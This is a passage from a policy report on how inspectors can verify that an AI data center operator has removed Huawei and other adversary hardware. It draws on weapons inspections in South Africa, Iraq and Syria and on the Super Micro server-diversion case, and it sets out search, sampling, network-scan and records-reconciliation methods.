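After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA also had to check what had happened to the bombs themselves. The best evidence again concerned the enriched uranium. The Atomic Energy Corporation had sent it to Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the bombs, and both had kept records. Inspectors compared their records and concluded that Armscor had returned all the uranium.

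The evidence for the other bomb parts was thinner. Workers had made brief handwritten lists of what they took apart. Inspectors compared these lists with logbooks from when Armscor built the bombs, and checked the identification numbers on surviving parts against the records. Nobody had kept dismantling records for the first bomb or for the experimental devices. Staff also hadn't recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experiments, because they thought of it as ordinary metal. A data center operator may likewise keep a full history of each expensive server but no records of the cameras.

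The team also interviewed the people who had run the program and visited its sites. An earlier visit showed how little inspectors can learn from a site when their hosts do not explain what it was for. In 1992, acting on information it had received, the team asked to see an air force target range at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert. It found a large metal shed with a concrete ramp on the floor, which officials said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. The team took samples and reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear weapons there. That finding was accurate, but the next year South Africa disclosed that it had dug two shafts at Vastrap for nuclear tests. IAEA inspectors then watched workers fill the shafts with sand and concrete.

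South Africa's openness after the speech made up for much of the missing paperwork. The government let the team into every facility they asked to see, including some it had not listed as part of the program, and gave the IAEA a standing invitation to return. Kelley concludes that the government's statements about the weapons work were true as far as anyone could determine. Even so, the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

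South Africa kept the names of its foreign suppliers secret because the suppliers could have been prosecuted for breaking sanctions. The inspectors could accept this partly because the uranium balance gave them another check. Huawei switches have no equivalent balance, so an operator that withheld its suppliers' names would remove one of the few ways to test whether its inventory was complete.

Inspectors can lose evidence too. The IAEA lost its day-to-day files on South Africa in the late 1990s, and when some of them turned up in 2008, it shredded them.

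### Iraq's secret destruction

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to let international inspectors supervise the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq declared some of them and hid others for about two months. It then secretly destroyed many of the hidden weapons and, by its own account, most of the relevant documents. Iraq later said it had wanted to get rid of items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process" with the inspectors.

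A UN commission called UNSCOM tried to confirm this until inspections stopped in December 1998. Its successor, UNMOVIC, resumed them in November 2002. By the following March, it had identified about 100 open questions, which its *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) sorts into 29 groups.

The imported missiles were among the easier items to trace. Iraq had bought 819 Scud missiles, and UNSCOM was satisfied that it could account for 817 of them. But inspectors could not find the remains of about 50 missile warheads. They also couldn't count the engine parts that Iraq said it had destroyed, because Iraq's methods had left too little to identify. The accounting for the 817 missiles also relied partly on Iraq's own claims. Iraq said it had used 14 of them as targets in a missile interception project, and UNMOVIC doubted that it would have used such valuable weapons as targets.

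Inspectors also dug for remains of the weapons. Iraq said it had destroyed all its filled biological R-400 bombs at one firing range, and UNSCOM searched the site in 1997. It found three intact bombs and fragments of about 20 more, then stopped because of the risk from unexploded munitions. Iraq resumed digging in February 2003. By March 3, it had recovered eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 other fragments. But the biological bombs had the same base plates as the chemical ones, so counting base plates could not establish how many biological bombs Iraq had destroyed.

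It was also unclear what had happened to about 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent. They were only about 4 percent of the 13,500 mustard shells that Iraq said it had left before the 1991 war, but UNMOVIC had recently confirmed that the agent stayed potent for more than 12 years. In March 2003 an Iraqi commission suggested that the shells might never have existed, because Iraq's accounts had used approximate figures.

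New documents could also add to the uncertainty. An Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had used 6,526 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared, so thousands more might be unaccounted for. Iraq replied that the officer who compiled the document had left out three air bases whose records no longer existed. UNMOVIC was still reviewing this explanation in March 2003.

Carelessness may explain some gaps. In January 2003 inspectors found 12 empty chemical rocket warheads in a storehouse, and Iraq said it had overlooked them since 1991. UNMOVIC thought this might mean Iraq had no complete inventory of such warheads, in which case it could not have fully accounted for them even if it wanted to.

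Iraq had also lied about important matters. It disguised its main biological weapons plant as a civilian factory, and admitted only in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents on a large scale. The next month Hussein Kamal, the official who had run the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted to more and handed over boxes of documents from Kamal's chicken farm.

Inspectors sometimes destroyed useful evidence themselves. Kelley recalls that when inspectors asked about a building they had blown up, the Iraqis replied, "you must have known if you blew it up." His first lesson for future inspectors is not to destroy anything until someone has analyzed it properly.

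### What the missing proof meant

US-led forces invaded Iraq in March 2003. The United States had given a hidden Iraqi arsenal as a reason for war, but that arsenal did not exist. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. It found no evidence that Iraq had kept Scud missiles or resumed making chemical weapons. American troops did find roughly 5,000 old chemical munitions over the following years, so Iraq's inventory was badly incomplete.

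Many people had treated the missing proof as evidence of hidden weapons. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the proof would be to exist if the claim were true:

odds of hiding, after no proof appears = earlier odds × (chance of no proof if hiding ÷ chance of no proof if honest)

Missing proof of disposal should worry an inspector much more at a well-run data center than in Iraq, as some invented numbers illustrate. If an honest operator with modern records could prove disposal 95 percent of the time, and an operator hiding equipment could fake convincing proof 30 percent of the time, missing proof would multiply the odds that the operator was hiding equipment by 70/5, or 14. Iraq said it had destroyed its papers, and it had melted or blown up much of the hardware. If its chance of lacking proof was 90 percent when telling the truth and 95 percent when lying, missing proof would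 raise the odds that it was lying by only about 6 percent.

Iraq's earlier lies still gave governments reasonable grounds for suspicion. Governments also could not drop the issue whenever proof was missing, because a country could then escape inspection by burning its files. UNMOVIC mostly handled this by describing weapons as unaccounted for, and it asked Iraq for evidence. Its chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council on March 7, 2003 that UNMOVIC needed credible accounts of the missing items, or the items themselves if they existed. He suggested interviews as another source of evidence when there were no authentic documents.

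Kelley writes that the United States kept pressing the nuclear inspectors to say publicly that there were "unsettled issues," and that the issues it chose were minor and unlikely ever to be resolved. Kelley was defending his own team's work, but the Iraq Survey Group's later search supports him. The IAEA had reported no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues in Iraq as of December 1998, and the Survey Group confirmed virtually all of the IAEA's findings.

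Commercial records helped the nuclear inspectors check specific accusations. In early 2003 they searched the files of Iraqi trading companies for suspicious purchases. They concluded that aluminum tubes were for rockets, not for enriching uranium as the United States had said, and that some suspicious magnets were for loudspeakers.

### Syria's undeclared weapons

In Syria, the gaps did conceal weapons. The Assad government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013 and declared a 1,300-ton stockpile, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*. Most of it left the country for destruction in 2014. Over the next decade, the government amended its declaration more than a dozen times as OPCW inspectors questioned it. The OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was accurate or complete (UN Geneva, 2026). Arab News' *What the discovery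 of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the OPCW found the government had tried to mislead the world about the program's scale.

After the Assad government fell in December 2024, Israel bombed several chemical weapons sites to keep their contents from extremists, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. The strikes may have destroyed weapons and records before inspectors could examine them.

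Syria's new government gave inspectors much better access. Noon Post's *Damascus Reopens the Chemical File* (2026) reports that the government handed over 34 boxes of documents in January 2026, and that a sample from one of the first 19 sites inspectors visited contained traces of a nerve agent. *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026) reports that in March the government announced a plan to find and eliminate what was left of Syria's chemical weapons, with money from seven other countries.

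Inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets in May, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Abdulghany puts the number at more than 70 and says inspectors also recovered ingredients for the nerve agent sarin, mixing equipment and thousands of pages of documents. He heads a Syrian human rights group that has long accused the Assad government of chemical attacks.

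These weapons were a tiny addition to the declared stockpile, but they were dangerous. Some of the bombs were the same type that Syrian jets had dropped in two attacks in 2017, according to Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). Both attacks came about three years after most of the declared chemicals had left the country.

In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such destruction since 2014. Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on November 26, again under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).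 Much work remains, because the OPCW suspects that there were about 100 locations beyond the 26 that Syria declared in 2013.

### How the three cases compare

| | South Africa | Iraq | Syria under Assad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Good for enriched uranium, patchy for other parts | Mostly destroyed, by Iraq's own account | Extensive, but withheld from inspectors |
| Access | Every site that inspectors asked to see | Obstructed at first, wide by early 2003 | Too limited to confirm the declaration |
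| Reasons to hide | Few after it decided to disclose the program | Fear of Iran, and earlier lies to cover up | It was still using chemical weapons |
| Outcome | No sign of remaining bombs | Nearly all weapons gone | Undeclared weapons remained |

Inspectors found serious gaps in both Iraq's and Syria's accounts, but the other evidence was very different. Victims and investigators kept reporting chemical attacks in Syria after 2014, while inspectors in Iraq found a few overlooked munitions and no active program. For a data center, a recent invoice for Huawei spare parts or a visit from a Huawei engineer would be comparable to the reports from Syria, and should worry an approving government more than a missing disposal receipt.

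Motives are harder to judge from outside. At least for nuclear weapons, Kelley rejects the common explanation that Saddam Hussein kept the world guessing to deter his enemies. Kelley points out that Iraqi officials said clearly in 2002 that the nuclear program was over and worked hard to prove it.

### What an operator can still produce

An operator that has already scrapped its Huawei equipment, as G42 says it has, can still offer several kinds of evidence:

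- **Matching records from different companies.** Inspectors could compare the operator's equipment list with the recycler's receipts, much as they compared the two South African agencies' uranium records. This works best if the companies have different owners.
- **Records that staff made for other reasons.** Reports by Iraq's nuclear safety staff on fire protection helped inspectors map the whole program. A data center might have fire plans, insurance schedules and old backups of its network monitoring software. A backup from before the removal is especially useful, because at that point staff had less reason to leave Huawei devices out.
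- **Leftover parts.** Spare parts, removed drives and circuit boards still at the recycler may carry serial numbers that inspectors can check against the list.
- **People.** Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of eight people who it said had moved and destroyed missile warheads. An operator could name the technicians and drivers who removed its equipment, and let inspectors interview them separately.

The operator should preserve this material before anyone asks for it. The nuclear inspectors in Iraq also had a good method for copying computer records. They made two exact copies of each hard drive and left one in Iraq under an IAEA seal. They also calculated a digital fingerprint of the drive, which would change if anyone altered the data. These steps allowed each side to prove any tampering by the other.

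The operator should also label estimates as estimates and disclose any losses. Iraq presented approximate figures as a full account, and inspectors then spent years looking for shells that may never have existed.

The approving government can help by specifying early what evidence it would accept. The Security Council required UNMOVIC to give Iraq tasks that were "clearly defined and precise," which UNMOVIC believed was partly meant to protect Iraq from ever-changing demands. UNMOVIC also accepted that it might never resolve some questions about the past, and that stronger monitoring could partly make up for this.

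That approach suits data centers better than it suited Iraq. A missing Huawei switch matters to the approving government mainly if it is still connected to the AI data center's network, while a missing mustard shell was dangerous anywhere. An operator that cannot prove what happened to every old switch can therefore offset much of the doubt by letting inspectors search the buildings it uses now.

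## What can inspectors find inside a data center, and how can they be misled?

Inspectors can find most adversary hardware unless someone has unplugged it, relabeled it or moved it to a room they don't know about. Any of these steps makes it much harder to find.

There seems to be no published procedure for searching a data center for unwanted equipment. The closest study is *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which sets out steps for inspectors from BIS or an accredited auditing firm to check that exported AI chips are still where they should be. Inspectors could adapt most of those steps to look for Huawei equipment.

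### Floor plans and rack maps

Before the visit, the operator sends the inspectors its inventory with serial numbers, its shipping and receiving logs, and either a floor plan or a rack map, which shows the device in each position of each rack. The operator also names the staff who will accompany the inspectors.

To search for adversary hardware, inspectors would also want the cabling and electrical drawings, a list of tenants, and plans of any nearby buildings that the operator or its affiliates use. They should get some of these from sources other than the operator, such as the construction company or the local fire authority, because an operator can hide a room by leaving it off its own floor plan.

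Power records can help expose a large omission, such as a hidden hall full of servers, because the site would use more electricity than its declared equipment should need. They would not reveal a few hidden switches, because 40 switches drawing 500 watts each use 20 kilowatts, or about 0.1 percent of the load at a 21-megawatt site like the one the CSIS researchers toured.

### Undeclared rooms and cables

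Inspectors should survey the building before they examine the racks. They can measure the rooms against the floor plan and open every door, including those of storerooms, battery rooms, the security office, tenants' cages and the rooms where telecom lines enter the building. They also need to look under raised floors and above ceilings. As they go, they mark every rack and loose device on their own map, whether or not the operator listed it.

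Inspectors can find equipment outside the building by tracing cables. If the operator has moved its Huawei switches to a shed across the road and connected them by optical fiber, inspectors can follow the fibers to where they leave the building and ask where each one goes.

They can also measure a fiber's length with an optical time-domain reflectometer, a handheld instrument that sends a pulse of light down the fiber and times the reflections. Light travels about 200 meters per microsecond in glass, so a reflection that returns after a 10-microsecond round trip comes from 1 kilometer away. If no cable route inside the building is longer than 300 meters, that fiber ends outside it. The operator normally has to disconnect a fiber for this test, so inspectors could test only some fibers on a working site.

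The instrument gives the distance to the far end but doesn't identify what is there. To find out, inspectors need the right to enter the second building, which the operator may not own. They could also miss the connection if it uses a radio link or runs through a carrier's equipment. Searching rooms and cables also won't find a switch that someone took off site the day before.

### Labels and covers

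Reading labels is the quickest way to check a device. Inspectors record the brand, model and serial number, then compare them with the inventory and purchase records. This catches adversary hardware that the operator forgot about or never tried to hide, which may be most of it.

Checking labels works badly against a device that is sold under another company's name or has a new sticker. Inspectors can ask a technician to log in to the device and display the model and serial number stored inside it. If those differ from the sticker, someone has either changed the label or replaced the main board. The stored details are harder to change than a sticker, though a skilled person can often change them. Some newer devices can sign these details cryptographically, which makes them harder to forge.

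Inspectors should also look inside a random sample of machines, picked on the spot so that the operator can't prepare them. A technician shuts each one down, slides it out of the rack and takes off the cover. The inspectors photograph the boards and compare them with a reference machine of the same model, much as INF inspectors used measurements of one missile to identify others. The comparison might reveal a Huawei network card in a server from an American brand.

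Inspectors who open machines would still miss many chips, including those under heat sinks and those with another company's markings. The operator also has to stop whatever a server is doing before inspectors can open it. If the server is one of hundreds training an AI model together, shutting it down can interrupt all of them. Inspectors will therefore probably open far fewer machines than they check by label.

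### Scanning the network

In a network scan, an inspector connects a laptop to the network, sends a short message to every address in a range, and records which addresses answer. Many replies identify the device's maker. For example, a switch may send its model name or show a login page with a logo. Each network port also has a hardware address, and the first part usually identifies the company that registered it, so the inspector can look up these addresses in the public register and pick out those registered to Huawei.

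The laptop can detect hardware addresses only on its own network segment, so inspectors have to connect to each segment in turn or ask for the switches' address tables. They need those tables anyway on networks that use IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, because one ordinary IPv6 segment has about 18 billion billion possible addresses. A scanner that tried a million per second would need more than 500,000 years to finish.

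Inspectors can also have a switch copy its traffic to a recording computer for several days, then check which devices and servers are communicating with each other. This can find a device that doesn't respond to scans but still sends messages. Regular traffic to Huawei's update servers would be a strong clue, even if encryption hid the contents.

A network scan can partly make up for a weak search of the building, because a switch in a shed across the road may respond just as one in the data hall would. But the scan usually can't show which building a switch is in, because a kilometer of fiber adds only about 10 microseconds to the round trip, and a device's response time can easily vary by more than that.

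Several kinds of equipment won't appear in a scan at all:

- An unplugged device sends nothing, so a Huawei router on a storeroom shelf is invisible.
- Cameras and cooling controls often have their own separate networks, which inspectors have to know about before they can scan them.
- The simplest switches pass on other devices' traffic without having an address of their own.
- An operator can set a device to ignore strangers, or hide it behind another device that answers for it.

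An operator can also change a hardware address with a few commands, so a Huawei device can appear to be from another maker. Operators have good reasons to restrict scanning, since some older building controllers crash when they receive unexpected messages, and recorded traffic can reveal customers' business. A reasonable compromise is for the operator's staff to run the scan while inspectors watch, choose the address ranges and keep a copy of the results, though the inspectors would still be relying on the operator's computer for accurate results.

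### How many devices to check

A large site may have too many devices for inspectors to examine each one. By the formula given earlier, the chance that a random sample of n devices out of N misses all k hidden ones is roughly:

(1 − n/N)^k

Suppose a site has 20,000 devices, of which 40 are hidden adversary devices. If inspectors check 500 at random, the chance of missing all 40 is (1 − 0.025)^40, or about 36 percent, so they have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. For a 95 percent chance, they need to check about 1,440, which would take two inspectors about a week and a half at five minutes a device. The number of checks needed for 95 percent is approximately n = 3N/k, where N is the total number of devices and k is the number hidden, which gives 1,500 here.

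The answer depends heavily on how many devices are hidden, as these chances of finding at least one show:

| Devices checked, out of 20,000 | 40 hidden | 10 hidden | 1 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 64% | 22% | 2.5% |
| 1,440 | 95% | 53% | 7% |
| 5,000 | More than 99.9% | 94% | 25% |

If inspectors check 1,440 devices and find nothing, that is good evidence that there aren't 40 hidden devices but almost no evidence that there isn't one, so the government has to decide in advance how many it is worried about. If 2,000 of the 20,000 devices are switches and routers, which handle everyone's traffic, inspectors could improve their chances by checking all of those and sampling only the rest.

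The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every adversary device they examine. If relabeling fools them half the time, the chance of success with 1,440 checks falls from 95 to 77 percent. They would need to check almost 2,900 devices to get back to 95 percent.

Another assumption is that inspectors choose devices one by one from across the site. Choosing whole racks would be quicker, but hidden devices may be close together. Suppose the site has 1,000 racks of 20 devices, and the 40 hidden devices fill two racks. Inspectors who check 72 complete racks examine the same number of devices, 1,440, but have only about a 14 percent chance of finding a hidden one.

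The most serious failure occurs when inspectors sample from the operator's inventory and the hidden devices are not on it. Leaving out only some of the devices also greatly reduces the chance of detection. If 30 of the 40 Huawei devices are in an unlisted storeroom and 10 are on the list, inspectors who sample 1,440 items have a 53 percent chance of finding at least one, though they may believe the chance is 95 percent.

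Inspectors are less likely to miss unlisted devices if they sample from their own map of the building rather than from the inventory. They number every rack position, shelf and wall cabinet they have seen and choose positions at random. An unlisted device then has the same chance of being chosen as a listed one, as long as it is in a room they found. This is the main reason to search the building before sampling. The result covers only the places on the map, and inspectors cannot calculate the chance that they missed a room.

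### Replica servers in the Super Micro case

People may go to a lot of trouble to fool an inspector. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

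The buyer still had to show that it had the servers. According to the indictment, the defendants filled its storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas, which they allegedly showed to Super Micro's own auditors in August 2025. Before an inspection the Commerce Department planned that December, two brokers allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers, then attached them to replicas and boxes. Prosecutors call one of the brokers, Ting-Wei Sun, a "fixer." Surveillance cameras recorded the relabeling.

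One of the defendants also allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection, as Avellar and Grunewald recount. When Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and put shipments on hold, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped control what auditors could see, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data center space.

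Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that sentencing is due in September 2027. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2026) reported in August that a judge had moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant.

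On December 8, prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, in a new indictment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The indictment alleges that the defendants diverted servers for Megaspeed, the Singapore company mentioned earlier, and its customers, among others. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao and Chang are still at large. Sun's plea makes the prosecutors' account much more credible, but they have not yet proved their case against the other three.

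### Presence and absence

The Super Micro inspectors were checking whether certain servers were in a warehouse. A check for presence is hard to cheat because the cheater has to produce something for inspectors to examine. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who meets them, look for signs that someone has moved a sticker, and make sure the equipment works, which would immediately expose a hollow replica.

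Inspectors would need to test only a few servers. If half the servers in a warehouse are replicas, an inspector who switches on ten at random has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing the fraud.

An operator with 40 Huawei switches can pass a check that they are absent without using any replicas. It can move the switches off site, or use the same hair dryer to replace their Huawei labels with others. The inspector has no object to test, and a successful deception looks exactly like an honest result. A missing AI server, by contrast, leaves an empty space where the inventory lists a server.

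Another method in Avellar and Grunewald's study has the same limitation. They propose that BIS pick AI chips at random by serial number and require the owner to ship them to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. They rate this method highly because an owner who has sold the chips to China can't send them in time. But a government can't ask an operator to send in a Huawei switch that the operator says it doesn't have.

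An operator could still use replicas to fake the disposal of its servers. Inspectors at a shredding plant may match each server's serial number to the baseline inventory, but the operator could put copied stickers on empty cases and shred those while the real servers kept running in another building. To prevent this, inspectors could attach their own tamper-evident seals while the servers are still installed and working, and look inside each server before it is shredded.

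An inspector can also ask for surveillance footage from the loading dock and main corridors for the days before a visit, especially those after the operator learned that inspectors were coming. Footage of technicians wheeling out switches would suggest that the operator was hiding equipment. The operator controls most of these cameras and could delete the recordings, but a gap on those days would also be suspicious.

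### Scheduled, short-notice and video inspections

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive and too expensive for routine use. They would reserve these inspections for risky exports and cases where something already looks wrong, partly because BIS has so few staff. They rate two kinds of video inspection as moderately effective. In one, inspectors watch fixed cameras remotely, and in the other, the operator's staff carry a camera around the site while an auditor tells them where to go.

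These ratings are for confirming where AI chips are, and the study gives a single rating to all on-site visits, whether scheduled or unannounced. The table's differences between scheduled and unannounced visits, and its last column, are therefore this report's judgments about how each method would work in a search for adversary hardware.

| Method | Cost | Intrusiveness | Reliability for locating AI chips | Main weakness in a search for adversary hardware |
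|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled visit | High | High | High | The operator has time to move or relabel equipment |
| Short-notice visit | Higher, with inspectors on standby | Highest | High | A few devices can still leave within hours |
| Fixed cameras | Lower | Moderate, mainly during installation | Medium | They show only the areas they cover |
| Guided video walkthrough | Lower | Moderate | Medium | The operator's staff hold the camera |

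A scheduled visit is best for slow, cooperative work. The operator can have drawings ready, arrange to shut down the machines that inspectors want to open, and have tenants there to unlock their cages. Such a visit is a reasonable way to check a baseline inventory if the operator has little to gain from leaving items off it.

Short notice makes hiding equipment harder, especially in large quantities. Two technicians who each take 15 minutes to disconnect a switch and carry it out can remove 40 in five hours, well within the 16 hours' notice under the INF Treaty. Removing 4,000 would take them about three weeks of nonstop work. The operator also has to keep its network running during the removal, and the logs will probably show a burst of disconnections just before the inspectors arrive. A government could require the operator to keep all equipment on site as soon as it receives notice, as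 the INF Treaty did with missiles.

Inspectors who have to get visas and fly in will rarely surprise anyone. A BIS officer already stationed in the country could arrive much sooner, if the operator and the host government have agreed to these visits in advance.

Video is cheaper and allows more frequent checks, but it gives a cheater more opportunities. Avellar and Grunewald worry that an operator could replace the live picture with an AI-generated one of a compliant hall. They suggest several defenses:

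- The auditor controls the encrypted video connection and makes unexpected requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack.
- Each camera has a cryptographic key in its hardware, so the auditor can confirm which camera the video came from.
- Every fixed camera is in view of at least one other, so that anyone who tampers with it appears on the second camera's recording.
- Laser scanners watch the same area, so a forger would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

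Suitable equipment may be hard to buy. Nuclear inspectors have purpose-built cameras that resist tampering, but these aren't sold commercially. The study found an ordinary security camera with the right kind of cryptographic hardware, but could not confirm that it records trustworthy times and locations.

These defenses help prove that the video is real, which matters most when inspectors are checking that a particular AI chip is present. They do less to prove that adversary hardware is absent. A genuine video of a clean hall doesn't show the room next door, and an employee carrying the camera can walk past a door that is missing from the auditor's floor plan. Inspectors working by video also can't easily feel behind a rack, follow a cable under the floor or notice a fresh patch of glue.

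Video is more useful after a thorough in-person visit. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the AI chips in a data center and then install cameras to make sure none leave. They believe governments could start doing this immediately. To check a removal claim, inspectors would use the cameras to monitor the doors and loading dock for incoming equipment. A sealed carton looks the same whatever it contains, so the operator would have to unpack each delivery in front of a camera and show the labels.

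## What can purchase and component records prove about hardware?

A search of the building shows what hardware is there that day, but not how much adversary hardware the operator used to have. Purchase records can help establish that amount, because somebody sold and shipped nearly every device. Component records list the parts inside the replacement hardware.

### Reconciling purchases with disposals

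An auditor first works out how many covered devices the operator ever acquired. Purchase orders and invoices give models, quantities and dates, and delivery notes often add serial numbers. Customs entries show what the operator imported. Maintenance contracts list devices under service, and the asset register lists devices in the operator's accounts. The auditor then compares the total with the receipts for scrapped and resold equipment.

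Suppose the records show that an operator bought 10,000 Huawei devices. A recycler recorded the serial numbers of 9,400 that it destroyed, and the operator has receipts for another 450 that it resold:

10,000 − 9,400 − 450 = 150

That leaves 150 devices, or 1.5 percent, unexplained. As with South Africa's uranium balance, the gap doesn't show that anyone is hiding something. Staff may have returned faulty switches to Huawei, or a clerk may have counted a chassis and its power supply as two devices, but the 150 could also be switches that are still running.

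Inspectors can use even an unexplained gap to work out how large a search they need. If all 150 devices were still in use on a site with 20,000 devices, a random check of 400 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Two inspectors could do that in about two days.

If the approving government requires destruction, as the FCC does for American carriers, the operator must also account for the 450 resold devices, which raises the total from 150 to 600. If the government accepts resale, the auditor should ask the buyers to confirm that they received the equipment and check whether any buyer shares an owner with the operator.

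A real balance also needs more terms:

starting stock + purchases + other arrivals = destroyed + resold + returned to supplier + still on site + unexplained

"Other arrivals" covers leased equipment, trial units and anything that came with an acquired company or building. G42 was founded in 2018, so its own purchase records should be fairly recent. But its data center company, Khazna, took over sites from the telecom company e& in 2021, and any Huawei equipment that came with those sites would not be in G42's purchase orders.

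Totals can balance even when the individual devices don't match, so an auditor who compares only totals can miss a problem. Suppose 100 of the 9,400 destroyed devices have serial numbers that do not appear in any purchase record. Then the recycler destroyed only 9,300 of the 10,000 known devices, and 250 known devices are unaccounted for. The extra 100 might be devices that the purchase records missed, or old servers that the operator bought to shred in place of its own.

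Accounting records may not list every device. Companies usually record cheap items such as cameras as ordinary expenses, so they never enter the asset register. One entry may also cover a whole room of network equipment. A write-off shows that the accountants stopped counting a device as an asset, which can happen years before anyone unplugs it. An auditor who starts from this year's register could miss a ten-year-old switch that still works, and should ask for earlier registers as well.

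### Records that outsiders keep

An operator can delete a line from its own ledger fairly easily. It is much harder to change the matching records at a bank, a shipping company and a customs office, especially if the auditor gets copies directly from them. The most useful records differ in who creates them and what they leave out:

| Record | Who creates it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
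| Purchase orders, asset registers and write-offs | The operator | Models, dates and costs | Staff can alter or omit entries |
| Customs entries | The importer or its broker, with a copy at the customs authority | Quantity, value and declared origin | They rarely include serial numbers and miss local purchases |
| Maintenance contracts | The service company and the operator | Devices under support, often by serial number | They miss devices without support |
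| Bank payments | The bank | Which sellers the operator paid, and when | They don't show what it bought |
| Sales records | A local distributor | Which devices it sold to the operator | The distributor may depend on Huawei for business |
| Destruction certificates | The recycler | Which devices it destroyed | The recycler may have copied the operator's list without checking it |

Maintenance contracts are especially good evidence because both the operator and the support provider have reasons to list the equipment accurately. An operator doesn't want to pay for support on a switch it no longer has, or leave out one its network depends on. If it was still paying for support on 150 switches last month, those switches probably still exist.

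A customs entry alone doesn't identify a network switch's brand. The tariff category covers every brand, and an entry that lists China as the origin could be for an American company's switch assembled in a Chinese factory. The auditor also needs the attached invoice, and the customs authority has to be willing to share its files. Emirati customs records would be less independent than a foreign bank's because of the UAE government's ties to G42.

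Huawei probably has the best list of the devices it sold. A manufacturer normally tracks serial numbers for warranty claims, so its records could reveal devices that an operator left off the inventory. But Huawei has little reason to help the United States remove its products, and Chinese law restricts companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without permission. The United States would also have trouble trusting the list, since Huawei could omit a device or add one to embarrass a former customer.

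The operator can overcome some of this by producing its old correspondence with Huawei, including warranty claims and support renewals. Local distributors may also be easier to approach because they are subject to the host country's law. But Huawei could have supplied some equipment directly, and even an honest distributor would not know about it.

### Parts lists for new hardware

A hardware bill of materials lists the components in a product and who supplied them. The main American template is *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, developed with technology and telecom companies. It uses nested lists, so the list for a server might include a network card, which has its own list of chips.

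For chips, the framework recommends naming both the company that sold the chip and the factory that made it. A buyer would need this information to comply with section 5949, the coming federal purchasing ban on chips from SMIC and two Chinese memory makers, because a chip's marking often doesn't name the factory.

CISA also points out that a supplier's statement of compliance is useful only for one point in time, while buyers can check a parts list again whenever the government changes its list of restricted companies. If the United States added the transceiver maker Innolight to the Covered List, for example, an operator with good parts lists could search them for Innolight the same day.

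A parts list may describe a product line rather than one particular machine. The framework includes a field for the share of a component that comes from each supplier. If half of a server model's power-control chips come from SMIC and half from another factory, that field would be 0.5, but the buyer couldn't tell from it which factory's chip is in a particular server. Batch numbers can narrow this down if the manufacturer recorded them.

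The framework is voluntary, and CISA acknowledges that formats still need work before companies can exchange lists easily. It covers who provided a component's firmware but not where that firmware originally came from. A list is also only as reliable as the information the manufacturer got from its suppliers. CISA does not appear to have published a newer version of the framework.

### Certificates signed at the factory

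A platform certificate avoids the problem of product-wide lists because it describes a single machine. NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) explains that the certificate ties a device to its manufacturer, model and serial number and lists its internal components. It works as follows:

1. The factory assembles the server and records its main parts.
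2. It also records the identity of the server's Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip with a secret key that is very hard to copy.
3. The manufacturer puts both in a certificate and signs it cryptographically, so that any later change to the text would invalidate the signature.
4. The buyer checks the signature on delivery, confirms that the security chip is the right one, scans the machine and compares its parts with the list.

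If someone replaced a memory module in transit, the scan should show a mismatch. Copying a genuine certificate onto another server would not work, because that server would have a different security chip.

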